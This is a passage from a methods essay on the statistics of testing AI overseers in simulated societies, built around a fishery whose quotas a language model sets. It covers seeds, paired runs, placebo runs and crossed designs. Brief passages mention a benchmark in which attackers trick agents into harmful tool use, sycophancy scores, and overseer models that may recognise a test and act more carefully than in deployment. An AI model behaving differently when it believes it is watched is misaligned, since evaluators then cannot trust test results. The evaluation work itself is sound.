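Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula squares the difference. Fisher's test is more conservative than this approximation and requires a few more runs when the numbers are small. Using matched runs, which share a seed and differ only in the overseer, can sometimes reduce the number needed.

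Five runs per policy are far too few to compare collapse rates for the lake. Even if the true rates were 60% and 20%, Fisher's test would give a *p*-value below 0.05 only about one time in seven. Finding no significant difference would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the overseer was harmful.

A small number of runs is equally weak evidence when none of them ends in collapse. If the true collapse rate is *r*, the chance of five runs without a collapse is (1 − *r*)⁵, which is 5% when *r* is 45%. Five clean runs therefore rule out only collapse rates above 45%, at the usual one-sided 95% level. Twenty clean runs lower that limit to 14%, and it takes 59 to get it below 5%. An evaluator who wants to certify an overseer as safe may need more runs than one who wants to show that it did harm.

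### Five seeds and 15 comparisons

The required number rises again when the evaluator has to correct for testing several outcomes. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, where a language model in a position like an overseer's writes a policy every ten steps for influencing 80 simulated agents. An equation, not a language model, determines each agent's probability of cooperating, which rises with its exposure to the influence.

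The system adds rival policies to the model's own, many of them designed to break the rules, and then selects one. The unconstrained version picks the policy with the highest predicted gain in cooperation. The filtered version first rejects policies that use fear, misleading or exaggerated claims, or too much pressure, then picks the most intense of the rest. The governed version applies the same filter, penalises manipulation and pressure, and weakens the influence that reaches the agents.

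De Curtò and de Zarzà ran each version with five seeds. They measured cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness, and multiplied the four into an overall score. Average cooperation was higher in the unconstrained version (0.860 vs. 0.761), but the overall score was higher in the governed one (0.737 vs. 0.650). Every governed run scored higher than every unconstrained run on autonomy, integrity, fairness and the overall score.

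With five runs per version, the strongest possible result is for all five scores from one version to be higher than all five from the other. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, and only 2 of them separate the scores this completely, so *p* = 2/252 = 0.0079. But the researchers compared three pairs of versions on five measures, for a total of 15 comparisons. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowered the threshold to 0.0033, and no result passed.

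With five seeds per version, no result could have passed the significance threshold. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores, not the distances between them, so the lowest p-value it can give for two groups of five is 0.0079. With six seeds per version, perfect separation between the groups would have given 2/924, or 0.0022, and passed.

The lack of significant differences after the Bonferroni correction is not evidence that the versions perform alike, since the governed and unconstrained versions differed by 4.9 standard deviations on the overall score and by 10.7 on autonomy. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes overlap, as they do here because the overall score is the product of the other four. An evaluator who had named the overall score in advance as the only main outcome, and governed against unconstrained as the only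 main comparison, could have kept the threshold at 0.05 and reached significance with the same five seeds.

The clean separation does not show that better policy choices caused the difference. The governed version also weakens the influence directly, and the formula for autonomy subtracts a multiple of the agents' exposure to that influence, so autonomy would have been higher even if the selected policies had been the same. Every run used the same language model and kind of network, so more seeds would not show whether the result holds for other models or networks.

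The study has much weaker support for a smaller claim, that filtering alone is insufficient. The abstract bases this conclusion on overall scores of 0.741 for the governed version and 0.733 for the filtered one, but both scores come from a single seed. Over all five seeds, the comparison gave *p* = 0.22 before any correction.

The single-seed results also show how easy it is to confuse variation within a run with variation between runs. De Curtò and de Zarzà give the governed score as 0.741 ± 0.047, but the 0.047 measures variation over the last 15 steps of one run. They also write that the single-seed values all lie within the 95% intervals from five seeds, but in their tables 8 of the 15 lie outside. That is not alarming in itself, because such an interval gives the range where the average probably lies, and single runs often fall outside it.

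### What researchers report

Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error with rewards, had the same problem with seeds some years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) showed that conclusions drawn from average scores over a few runs could change under a fuller statistical analysis. It recommended reporting intervals and the whole distribution of scores.

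They also recommended the interquartile mean, which averages the results after leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. This keeps a few extreme scores from dominating a comparison of algorithms. It would be a poor choice for the lake, because leaving out the five lowest of the 20 final stock levels under the fixed quota would remove all four collapses.

Nearly all studies that simulate societies report a single run, according to reviews cited in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025). That paper simulated 30 days on a technology forum 30 times and gave 99% intervals for the results. Because real communities also vary, it compared the simulation with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum, Voat. In an earlier sample of ten such periods, the number of users ranged from 385 to 721.

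Few other studies do as many runs. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy of up to 1,000 households and calls its patterns robust based on three seeds. *The Energy Society* uses five seeds per setting and lists low statistical power among its limitations. *Guardrails Between Agents* uses three to five runs per condition and omits significance tests for that reason. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* uses ten runs by default but five for its robustness checks.

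A large simulated population can make a study look better supported than it is. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents seven case studies and reports the number of runs for each. Three have between 3 and 10 runs per condition, and the other four have only one. One of those four simulates 250,000 households, but without repeated runs it cannot show how much the outcome varies by chance.

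With only 20 or so runs per policy, an evaluator can publish the outcome of every run. *Why Are We Moral?* plots all 20 of its replicate runs and puts a star on the ones shown in its main figure, so readers can check whether those were typical.

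## Swapping the overseer while holding the world fixed

So far the lake's 20 runs under the model and its 20 under the fixed quota have been two separate sets. An evaluator can learn more from the same number of runs by planning them as 20 pairs. The two runs in a pair share the weather and the luck of the breeding season, and only the overseer differs. The experiment has five steps:

1. Fix the environment, including the fishing agents' prompts, the exact version of the language model behind them and its settings.
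2. Draw 20 seeds, and give ten of them drought and ten mild weather.
3. Run each seed twice, once with the model as overseer and once with the fixed quota, alternating which goes first.
4. Check in the logs that the quotas differed between the two runs and that nothing else in the set-up did.
5. Compare the two outcomes within each pair.

Suppose the 20 pairs turn out like this:

| | Collapse under the fixed quota | Survival under the fixed quota |
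|---|---|---|
| **Collapse under the model** | 4 pairs | 8 pairs |
| **Survival under the model** | 0 pairs | 8 pairs |

The totals are still 12 and 4 collapses. McNemar's test, which is made for pairs like these, uses only the pairs whose two runs ended differently. If the policies were equally risky, each of those 8 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability that all 8 go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gave 0.02 for the same totals.

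Results of such swaps are rarely one-sided. In the simulated fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, each of eight language models played five seeds with and without the power to pass laws, giving 40 pairs. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75.0% of runs with laws and 52.5% without. Twelve pairs succeeded only with laws and three only without (*p* = 0.035), but correcting for six such tests raised *p* to 0.211. The study swapped an institution rather than an overseer, but the same arithmetic applies.

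### Why pairing helps

Let *X* be 1 if the stock collapses under the model and *Y* be 1 if it collapses under the fixed quota. The variance of their difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The covariance, Cov(*X*, *Y*), measures how much the two outcomes vary together. It is zero when the runs are independent. It is positive when a bad seed tends to hurt both policies, and some of the random variation then cancels out of the difference between the outcomes.

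On the lake, both runs collapsed in 4 of 20 pairs, or 0.20. Unrelated runs with the same collapse rates would both collapse in 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 of pairs, so the covariance is 0.08. The standard error of the difference is then

√((0.24 + 0.16) / 20) = 0.14 for separate sets of runs

√((0.24 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.08) / 20) = 0.11 for pairs

The estimated effect is still 40 percentage points, but its 95% interval narrows from 12–68 points to about 19–61. Separate sets of runs would need about 33 runs per policy to be as precise.

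A shared seed does not guarantee this gain. Suppose the model still had 12 collapses and the fixed quota 4, but both runs collapsed in 2 pairs, only the model's in 10, only the fixed quota's in 2 and neither in 6. McNemar's test would then give *p* = 0.04, and the standard error would be 0.15, slightly larger than without pairing.

### Keeping the random draws matched

Two runs with the same seed stop sharing the same chance events once one draws more random numbers than the other, and the cause can be trivial. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, and these extra draws alter other people's infections and recoveries.

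The same misalignment could happen on the lake if the program draws a number to decide whether an inspector notices each catch over the quota, and the model's quotas lead to more cheating than the fixed quota. According to Buffalo and colleagues, such misalignment can even make the covariance negative, so that sharing a seed adds noise to the comparison.

A common remedy is to give each source of chance its own stream of random numbers, such as one for breeding and another for inspections. Extra inspections then don't change the breeding draws, although they still shift the draws for later inspections. A more thorough remedy is to calculate every draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "breeding, month 7". The evaluator then has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. For example, an inspection draw could be tied to a particular agent or to the tenth boat checked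 that month, and each choice assumes something different about what stays the same when the overseer changes.

Even perfectly matched random draws help less as the two worlds diverge. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) matched the draws for every decision by every simulated person at every time step to estimate how many HIV infections a circumcision programme would prevent. Compared with sharing only a seed, full matching cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision by a factor of 24 at five years, 2.3 at 20 years and 1.4 at 50 years. The advantage shrank because the programme eventually affected almost everyone.

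The saving from matching also depends on how much of the population the change reaches. In another simulation by Klein and colleagues, of a treatment that prevents severe bleeding after childbirth, the saving was 38-fold when the treatment reached 10% of mothers and 3-fold when it reached 90%. An overseer's quotas reach every fishing agent every month, so a modest gain like the lake's is more realistic than a tenfold saving.

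The randomness in the language models' word choices is harder to match. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes a way for different models to sample their answers using the same source of randomness. On benchmark tests, this method reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. Evaluators who use hosted models usually can't control the sampling this way. Their paired runs then share only the random events in the simulated world, which makes the comparison less precise but does not bias it.

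### Placebo runs

An evaluator can measure the effect of chance with a placebo comparison, in which two sets of runs differ only in something that should not matter. On the lake, the simplest placebo is to run the same model as overseer twice on each seed. If the stock collapses in one run and survives in the other in 5 of 20 such pairs, some of the 8 uneven pairs in the main comparison may also be due to chance, though the same overseer would rarely do better in all 8 by chance alone.

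*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) shows how large a placebo difference can be. Bounite and Iklassov ran one agent twice on the same 400 cases from a benchmark that tests whether attackers can trick language-model agents into using a harmful tool. They changed only Python's hash seed, a setting that happened to alter the order in which the agent saw its tools. The result changed in 59 cases.

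A proposed defence seemed to lower the success rate of attacks by 4.5 percentage points with one hash seed and by 1.8 with another. Undefended runs of the same agent differed from each other by up to 5 points, which is more than either apparent benefit. Fixing the hash seed made every run exactly repeatable, but it also hid this variation. If an evaluator runs both overseers on one fixed seed, anyone can reproduce the result, but it may not hold for any other seed.

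### Replacing the model behind a whole town

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports the most extensive experiment of this kind. The researchers simulated 100 language-model agents earning wages, running businesses and setting prices in a real neighbourhood of Pokhara, Nepal. The program accounted for every rupee. They analysed 91 runs with seeds from one shared pool, so they could compare runs that had the same seed but differed in one factor.

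In one set, they replaced the town's map with an independently generated one as a placebo. In the second, they removed the agents' tools for writing, searching and reflecting on memories. In the third, they replaced the model behind the agents, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the average change from the ordinary town after two simulated weeks, with an asterisk where *p* was below 0.05.

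| Outcome | Duplicate map (6 pairs) | No memory (6 pairs) | Different model (9 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of wealth (Gini) | +0.1% | +0.4% | +5.8%* |
| Median wealth | −0.2% | −4.1% | −22.9%* |
| Agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking | −7.5% | −9.0% | +62.4%* |
| Actions (tool calls) per run | +9.0%* | −5.3% | +25.8%* |
| Failure rate of economic actions | −15.5%* | −4.4% | +110.4%* |

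Replacing the model changed every measured outcome. Removing memory had no detectable effect on economic outcomes, but it did change one social measure, with invitations to talk failing 2.2% less often. Changing the environment also had a narrower effect than replacing the model. Increasing the number of tourists twelvefold raised business revenue 4.6-fold, but wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, and median wealth did not change detectably.

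As with de Curtò and de Zarzà's five seeds, the small number of runs limits how low the *p*-values can go. With nine pairs, the test's lowest possible value is 2/2⁹, or 0.004, and every outcome reached it. All nine pairs therefore differed in the same direction on every measure, which is strong evidence of a difference.

With six pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031, and a single pair in the opposite direction would raise it above 0.05. The memory test could therefore have missed a real effect, such as the 4.1% drop in median wealth. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge this. They had planned 30 seeds per condition, with 15 as a fallback, but had nine or fewer after they switched to running the models themselves.

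The placebo's new map should have made no difference, but the agents took 9.0% more actions and their economic actions failed 15.5% less often. Two differences among eight measures could be chance, or the new layout may have made the town easier to use. A stricter placebo would have repeated the same runs on the original map. The new model's effects on these two measures were much larger, but a 10% change in the number of actions would have been hard to distinguish from the placebo's effect.

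The swap also changed more than the model. To get gpt-oss-20b working, the researchers doubled the length limit on its replies, turned off a form of data compression and added a step that repaired the names of the actions it requested. Before that repair, errors in the names corrupted 16–35% of its actions. Some of the lost wealth may therefore reflect how well the model worked with the software rather than its economic judgement. A third model could not run the town because the server rejected the format of its requests, and the researchers excluded its six runs.

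All of the swaps lasted two simulated weeks, which may be too short. The correlation between the agents' wealth rankings at the start and at the end was 0.964 across nine two-week runs, 0.832 across four 12-week runs and 0.752 in the only 26-week run, which could be unusual. These figures still suggest that a town can look settled at two weeks and change a good deal later, and nobody knows whether the new model's effects would have grown or faded.

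Regmi and colleagues also experimented within single runs. They gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents and compared them with the other 80, who lived in the same town and faced the same chance events. About 13 days later, the 20 still held 96.7% of the money. An evaluator can use this design when an overseer's decisions affect members separately, as a grant does. It would not work for the lake's quotas, because all the other agents can catch the fish that one agent leaves in the water.

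### Changing only the agent in charge

The town had no overseer. The researchers replaced the model behind all 100 agents at once, so the study shows that the choice of model matters to a population, not that one agent in authority can change the outcome. The equivalent for the lake would be to replace the model behind the 20 fishing agents as well as the model behind the agent that sets quotas. If the stock then survived, nobody could tell whether the quotas or the fishing had improved.

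Swapping only the overseer puts the same 20 fishing agents, with the same model, prompts and settings, under a different decision-maker. This can give a different result from swapping every agent's model. *Agents that Matter* (2026) replaced the models in teams of agents one at a time, starting with the agent it ranked as most influential. Replacing that agent's model maintained or improved success in 92% of settings, but replacing every agent's model always reduced success. In teams with a coordinator, performance held up longer when the coordinator kept its original model.

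Faulkner and colleagues came close to swapping only the overseer in their simulated fishery. In one part of the experiment, a single leader stayed in charge throughout, and only that leader's character varied, while the other seven agents had neutral characters. When all the agents ran on GPT-4o, the survival rate over ten seeds was 0.90 with a leader characterized as caring about the group as well as itself, and 0.00 with a leader characterized as trying to outdo the others.

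The leader also fished, so this result is not decisive evidence about leadership. The competitive leader caught an average of 34.73 units per round, compared with 4.90 for the cooperative leader. By the paper's formula, a full lake with average regrowth could support a total catch of 50, so the competitive leader alone took more than two thirds of that amount. The lake may have collapsed because of the leader's catch, its policy or both. To measure the policy's effect, an evaluator should give the overseer no catch of its own, as in the lake example.

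In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) changed a manager agent's behaviour by changing its instructions. The manager divided a programming job among eight coder agents, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so each team had to choose between safety and savings.

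In the basic version, the manager only split up the work. In other versions, its instructions were to write a safety document for the whole team before dividing the task, to put one coder in charge of the safety of the finished program, or to do both. The researchers ran each version about 30 times with each of five models. The table shows the average gain over the basic team. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task, and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

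| What the manager did | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a safety document | +15 points | +5 points |
| Appointed a safety lead | +26 points | +2 points |
| Did both | +32 points | +9 points |

These gains include everything the coders did in response to the manager, so they are effects of the manager's behaviour in the sense that matters for an overseer. Giving all eight coders personal responsibility for safety, without a lead, did not reliably help with the sepsis program. The effect of appointing a lead depended heavily on the model. The sepsis score rose by 79 points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and fell by about 1 point with the older Claude Opus 4.1. Srinivasan and colleagues compared separate sets of runs, not matched pairs, but effects as large as the one for Mythos Preview are easy to detect with 30 runs.

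The researchers also examined why a safety lead helped. Teams with one more often tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit on the sepsis task. The researchers note that this percentage is weaker evidence than the total gain, because they assigned the manager's instructions at random but only observed whether the coders tested anything. Something else could have made some teams both more careful and more successful. An evaluator who swaps the lake's overseer can likewise measure its total effect on collapse directly, but needs further experiments to show that, say, cheating by the fishing agents was the reason.

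Identical prompts do not guarantee an identical population. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model playing a person fills in missing details from the conversation. A model told only that it is a 30-year-old man may play a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical language, and someone less active when the coach speaks in general terms. The two coaches then have different clients, so comparing client satisfaction is no longer fair.

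To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people about things that the experiment could not have changed. On the lake, an evaluator could ask the fishing agents whether they had children before the first month. If 30% say yes under the model and 50% under the fixed quota, the two populations differ on a trait that no quota could have affected and that might influence how much they fish. Small samples always differ a little, so the evaluator should compare this gap with the one between placebo runs. The evaluator can correct the difference by writing the trait into the prompts, so that each agent has the same family in both runs. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, adding traits relevant to the outcome reduced the bias, but adding less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

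If the fishing agents stand in for real people, whose pasts do not change with the quota, such drift is an error and the evaluator should remove it. If a company plans to deploy the same AI agents under the overseer, the drift is part of the overseer's effect.

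## Separating the overseer's policy from the environment

The paired runs put the model's effect on the lake at 40 percentage points, but that figure averages over two kinds of weather. Split by weather, the same 40 runs look like this:

| | Mild weather | Drought | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses under the model | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 60% |
| Collapses under the fixed quota | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 20% |
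| Effect of the model | +20 points | +60 points | +40 points |

An evaluator who tested only in drought would have reported an effect of 60 points, and one who tested only in mild weather would have reported 20. Neither would know whether the result held in other environments. A policy that does harm in one environment may be bad in general, or it may have a weakness that only this environment exposes, such as reacting late when the fish breed poorly. Swapping policies in a single environment cannot distinguish these two cases, and more runs there would only measure the same effect more precisely.

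The same change can even have opposite effects on different models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six language models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold splits each question among several calls to the model and combines the answers. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Testing only one of these two models would have given the wrong idea of how the scaffold affects the other.

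### Crossing policies with environments

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every policy runs in every environment. The 40 lake runs are a small example, with two policies and two kinds of weather. Drought adds 60 percentage points to the collapse rate under the model but only 20 under the fixed quota. Policy and weather therefore interact, and the evaluator cannot call the model's effect general across these environments.

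Whether the model and the weather interact depends on the scale. The model triples the risk of collapse in both mild weather and drought, so its effect is the same as a ratio, but in percentage points the effect is three times as large in drought. Percentage points are more useful for deciding where to deploy an overseer because they give the number of extra collapses, which is 20 per 100 lakes in mild weather and 60 in drought.

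Interactions also take more runs to confirm than average effects. The model's run collapsed while its matched run did not in 2 of the 10 mild pairs and 6 of the 10 drought pairs. By Fisher's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time if the weather made no difference to the model's effect. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about 23 pairs in each kind of weather, or 92 runs. The existing 40 runs are good evidence that the model raises the risk of collapse on average, but they only suggest that it does more harm in drought.

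Larger designs quickly require many runs. Five policies in six environments, with 20 runs of each combination, would take 600 runs. An evaluator who cannot do that many can choose the settings of each run at random. Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues did this with simulated social networks of language-model agents in *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026). Their seven settings had 1,024 possible combinations, and they used 595 runs to estimate the average effect of each setting and look for interactions between pairs of settings.

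### How much of the variation is chance

A crossed design also lets the evaluator divide the variation in outcomes among its sources. Suppose a collapse counts as 1 and a survival as 0. The stock collapsed in 16 of the 40 runs, so the average is 0.40 and the total variance is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rates of 0.60 and 0.20 each lie 0.20 from the average: 0.20² | 0.04 | 17% |
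| Environment | The rates in drought and mild weather are also 0.60 and 0.20: 0.20² | 0.04 | 17% |
| Interaction | Each combination lies 0.10 from the sum of the separate effects: 0.10² | 0.01 | 4% |
| Chance | The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four combinations | 0.15 | 62% |

The model's policy adds 0.20 to the average collapse rate and mild weather subtracts 0.20, so if the effects simply added up, the model's rate in mild weather would be 0.40. The observed rate is 0.10 lower, at 0.30, and the interaction term measures differences like this. These calculations treat the observed rates as the true ones, but with ten runs per combination, chance also inflates the first three terms a little.

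Chance accounts for about 62% of the variance even though the model triples the risk, because each run ends as either 0 or 1 while the probabilities lie in between. In a run with the model and mild weather, the risk of collapse is known to be 0.30, but no one can tell from this whether the stock will collapse. The chance term would disappear only if every combination of conditions had a collapse rate of 0 or 1.

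Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, found a more extreme case in baseball. Differences in skill among major-league batters explain about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a single turn at bat produces a hit. The median of 61 guesses by psychologists at Yale was 25%. Yet a batter well above average gets about 320 hits in 1,000 turns, compared with 220 for one well below average. Abelson's explanation is that the effect of skill accumulates over a season.

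An overseer's effect accumulates in the same way. Suppose a company puts one policy in charge of 100 separate lakes, half of them in drought. It can expect about 60 collapses under the model and 20 under the fixed quota, and chance would usually change either number by no more than 8. The policy explains 17% of the variance in whether one lake collapses but 96% of the variance in how many of the 100 do, so a low share for a single lake does not excuse a harmful overseer.

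These shares also depend on which environments the evaluator included. The table shows how the shares for the same two policies change with the proportion of drought runs.

| Runs with drought | Total variance | Policy | Weather | Interaction | Chance | Policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 6% |
| Half | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 17% |
| All | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 38% |

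The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this objection to studies that divide human traits between genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), he points out that the variance due to genes depends on which environments are common, and that the variance due to environment depends on which genes are common. Removing one source of variation need not reduce the total. On the lake, an evaluator who removes all variation in the weather by running only droughts still has a total variance of 0.24.

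*MedicalHarness* (2026) shows that whether the model or the harness (scaffold) has more effect on medical AI agents' scores can depend on which models are compared. Across all five models, changing the model made more difference than changing the harness in each of four test environments. With only the three main models, the harness made more difference in one of the four.

A small share of the variance can also result from large effects that cancel out. In Gringras's tests, scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variance, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Yet one scaffold moved two models' sycophancy scores by more than 16 points in opposite directions. The table of collapse rates is more informative than the shares, so an evaluator who reports the shares should print the rates next to them.

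### Why an interaction has no unique split

The collapse rate is 10% under the fixed quota in mild weather and 90% under the model in drought. It is tempting to ask how many of those 80 extra points come from the policy and how many from the drought. The answer depends on which one the evaluator changes first:

policy first: 10% → 30% → 90%, so the policy adds 20 points and drought adds 60

drought first: 10% → 30% → 90%, so drought adds 20 points and the policy adds 60

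Each change adds 20 points on its own, and the other 40 appear only when both are present. With more data, we could estimate those 40 points more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which change they belong to. Rules such as the Shapley value can divide them, but these rules rest on a convention about what is fair.

Lewontin compares this to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man makes the mortar and the other does the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall cannot show who contributed more. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for a trait in one individual, though one of them may account for more of the variation in a population. An evaluator can still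 say how much each change would lower the risk. In a drought, replacing the model with the fixed quota lowers it by 60 points, and so would ending the drought while keeping the model.

### The parts of a test that count as environment

Weather is an obvious part of the lake's environment, but other parts are easy to overlook because the designers chose them once and never varied them. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists such choices in a checklist called TRAILS. Some choices concern the design itself, such as the model behind the agents, their personalities, how much they remember, who can interact with whom and how many there are. Others concern only how the same design is presented to the agents, such as the order of instructions or whether a description is in prose or a table.

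A prompt's formatting can greatly change a model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player had a persona, a short description of a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was in prose, but only 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. An earlier paper by the same group, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports a gap of 76 percentage points. The same change lowered cooperation by 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 1.3 for DeepSeek V3.2.

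The prose and the list differ slightly in wording, so layout may not fully explain the difference in cooperation. For GPT-5.2, layout probably explains most of it, because cooperation stayed at about 97% when a third version put almost exactly the list's phrases into a table. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the list and the table both cut cooperation by about 36 points, which could easily be an effect of the wording.

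Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the size of this effect. Changing the prompt from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four opponents with fixed strategies, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. DeepSeek's cooperation changed more against the fixed opponents (10 points) than between copies (about 1 point). On the lake, rewriting the fishing agents' character prompts could therefore change how much the whole group fishes. If it changed the collapse rate equally under both overseers, the comparison between them would still be valid. The evaluator can check this by including the format as a factor in the crossed design.

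The environment also includes incentives and the language that describes them. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more often when the instructions referred to cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, even though the payoffs were the same. The other three models' cooperation rates changed by at most 9 points. Changing the rules can matter just as much, as it did in Chupilkin's markets.

Tools and other software can change the task without anyone intending it. In Gringras's tests, the scaffold that splits up questions lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, while the other two changed it by at most 2 points. Splitting often removed the multiple-choice options, so in most calls the model answered an open question instead. A tool that summarises the lake's stock reports could likewise leave out the one figure that should have prompted a lower quota.

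Results from a small group may not hold for a large one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which random pairs of agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the group usually settles on one word. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers first recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

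Groups of 3 GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African" settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for groups of 10, 98.1% for 100 and 100% for 1,000. Group size could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues call these results collective misalignment, meaning a mismatch between the group's choice and its members' initial preferences, not a conflict with human values. Their game has no overseer and no shared resource, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result for 20 fishing agents applies to 200.

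The model behind the population is often the most important choice. In the social networks of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, the model explained more of the variance than any other setting both in how easily a classifier could recognise the agents' posts as AI-written (26.6%) and in how the group's level of agreement changed (9.0%). The number of agents explained slightly more of the variance than the model did in how often agents changed their opinions, but the researchers suspect this is because of how they surveyed the agents. Some settings mattered only in combination. For example, letting agents see their own survey answers made those who changed their minds more likely to join the majority, but only in networks of at least 1,024 agents.

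The overseer's instructions are harder to classify as policy or environment. The designers supply them along with the environment, but the instructions also help determine how the model chooses its actions. An evaluator who uses only one version of the instructions has tested one configuration of the model, and should also vary the instructions before drawing conclusions about the model itself.

Extra runs do not average out the effects of these choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which shrinks with averaging, from the effects of fixed choices such as the model or the scoring method, which shrink only when researchers average over several alternatives. An easy improvement for the lake is to write five versions of the fishing agents' prompts and spread the 20 pairs across them, using the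 same version for both runs in a pair.

### Collective effects that vanish under stricter conditions

Sometimes the designers have built the outcome into the environment. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 42 studies of simulated societies against six principles. Under these principles, agents should have distinct profiles, interact with one another, keep memories, receive no unnecessary steering and be unaware of what the experiment is testing, and researchers should compare the results with data from real societies. Of the 34 studies with enough information to evaluate, 31 broke at least one.

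The researchers then repeated five of the experiments under stricter conditions. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.11% to 32.78%. Another experiment tested the theory that groups of three drift towards balanced patterns of friendship, in which, for example, two friends share an enemy. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when the agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom and were not told the purpose of the experiment. The conversation made little difference. Hiding the purpose caused more of the drop, since agents in the original version often cited the theory in their reasoning.

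Both problems could affect the lake. If the fishing agents are prompted to be greedy, the stock may collapse under almost any overseer, and the collapse will be weak evidence about the quotas. The agents may also recognise the test. Zhou and colleagues asked five models to infer the purpose of each study from its prompts, and all five identified the purpose of Piatti and colleagues' experiment with shared resources. An overseer that recognises a famous test of cooperation may behave more carefully than it would in a real fishery.

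Zhou and colleagues intend their principles for studies that make claims about people, and they accept that simpler simulations can help isolate a mechanism. If a company will deploy the same AI agents with the same prompts, the agents' lack of human variety is part of the real environment, and the evaluator should keep it. Steering matters in either case, because an instruction that exists only in the test can cause an outcome that would never occur in deployment.

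### Testing whether the environment forces the outcome

The claim that an environment forces a collapse is a claim about every reasonable overseer, so a comparison with one alternative cannot establish it. The evaluator needs a range of them:

1. Fix one environment and one definition of collapse.
2. Assemble different kinds of overseer, such as several models, a simple rule, an established formula, a competent human and the best policy that a search can find.
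3. Give them all the same powers and reports, and run each one many times.
4. Conclude that the environment forces the collapse only if all of them fail, including the best.

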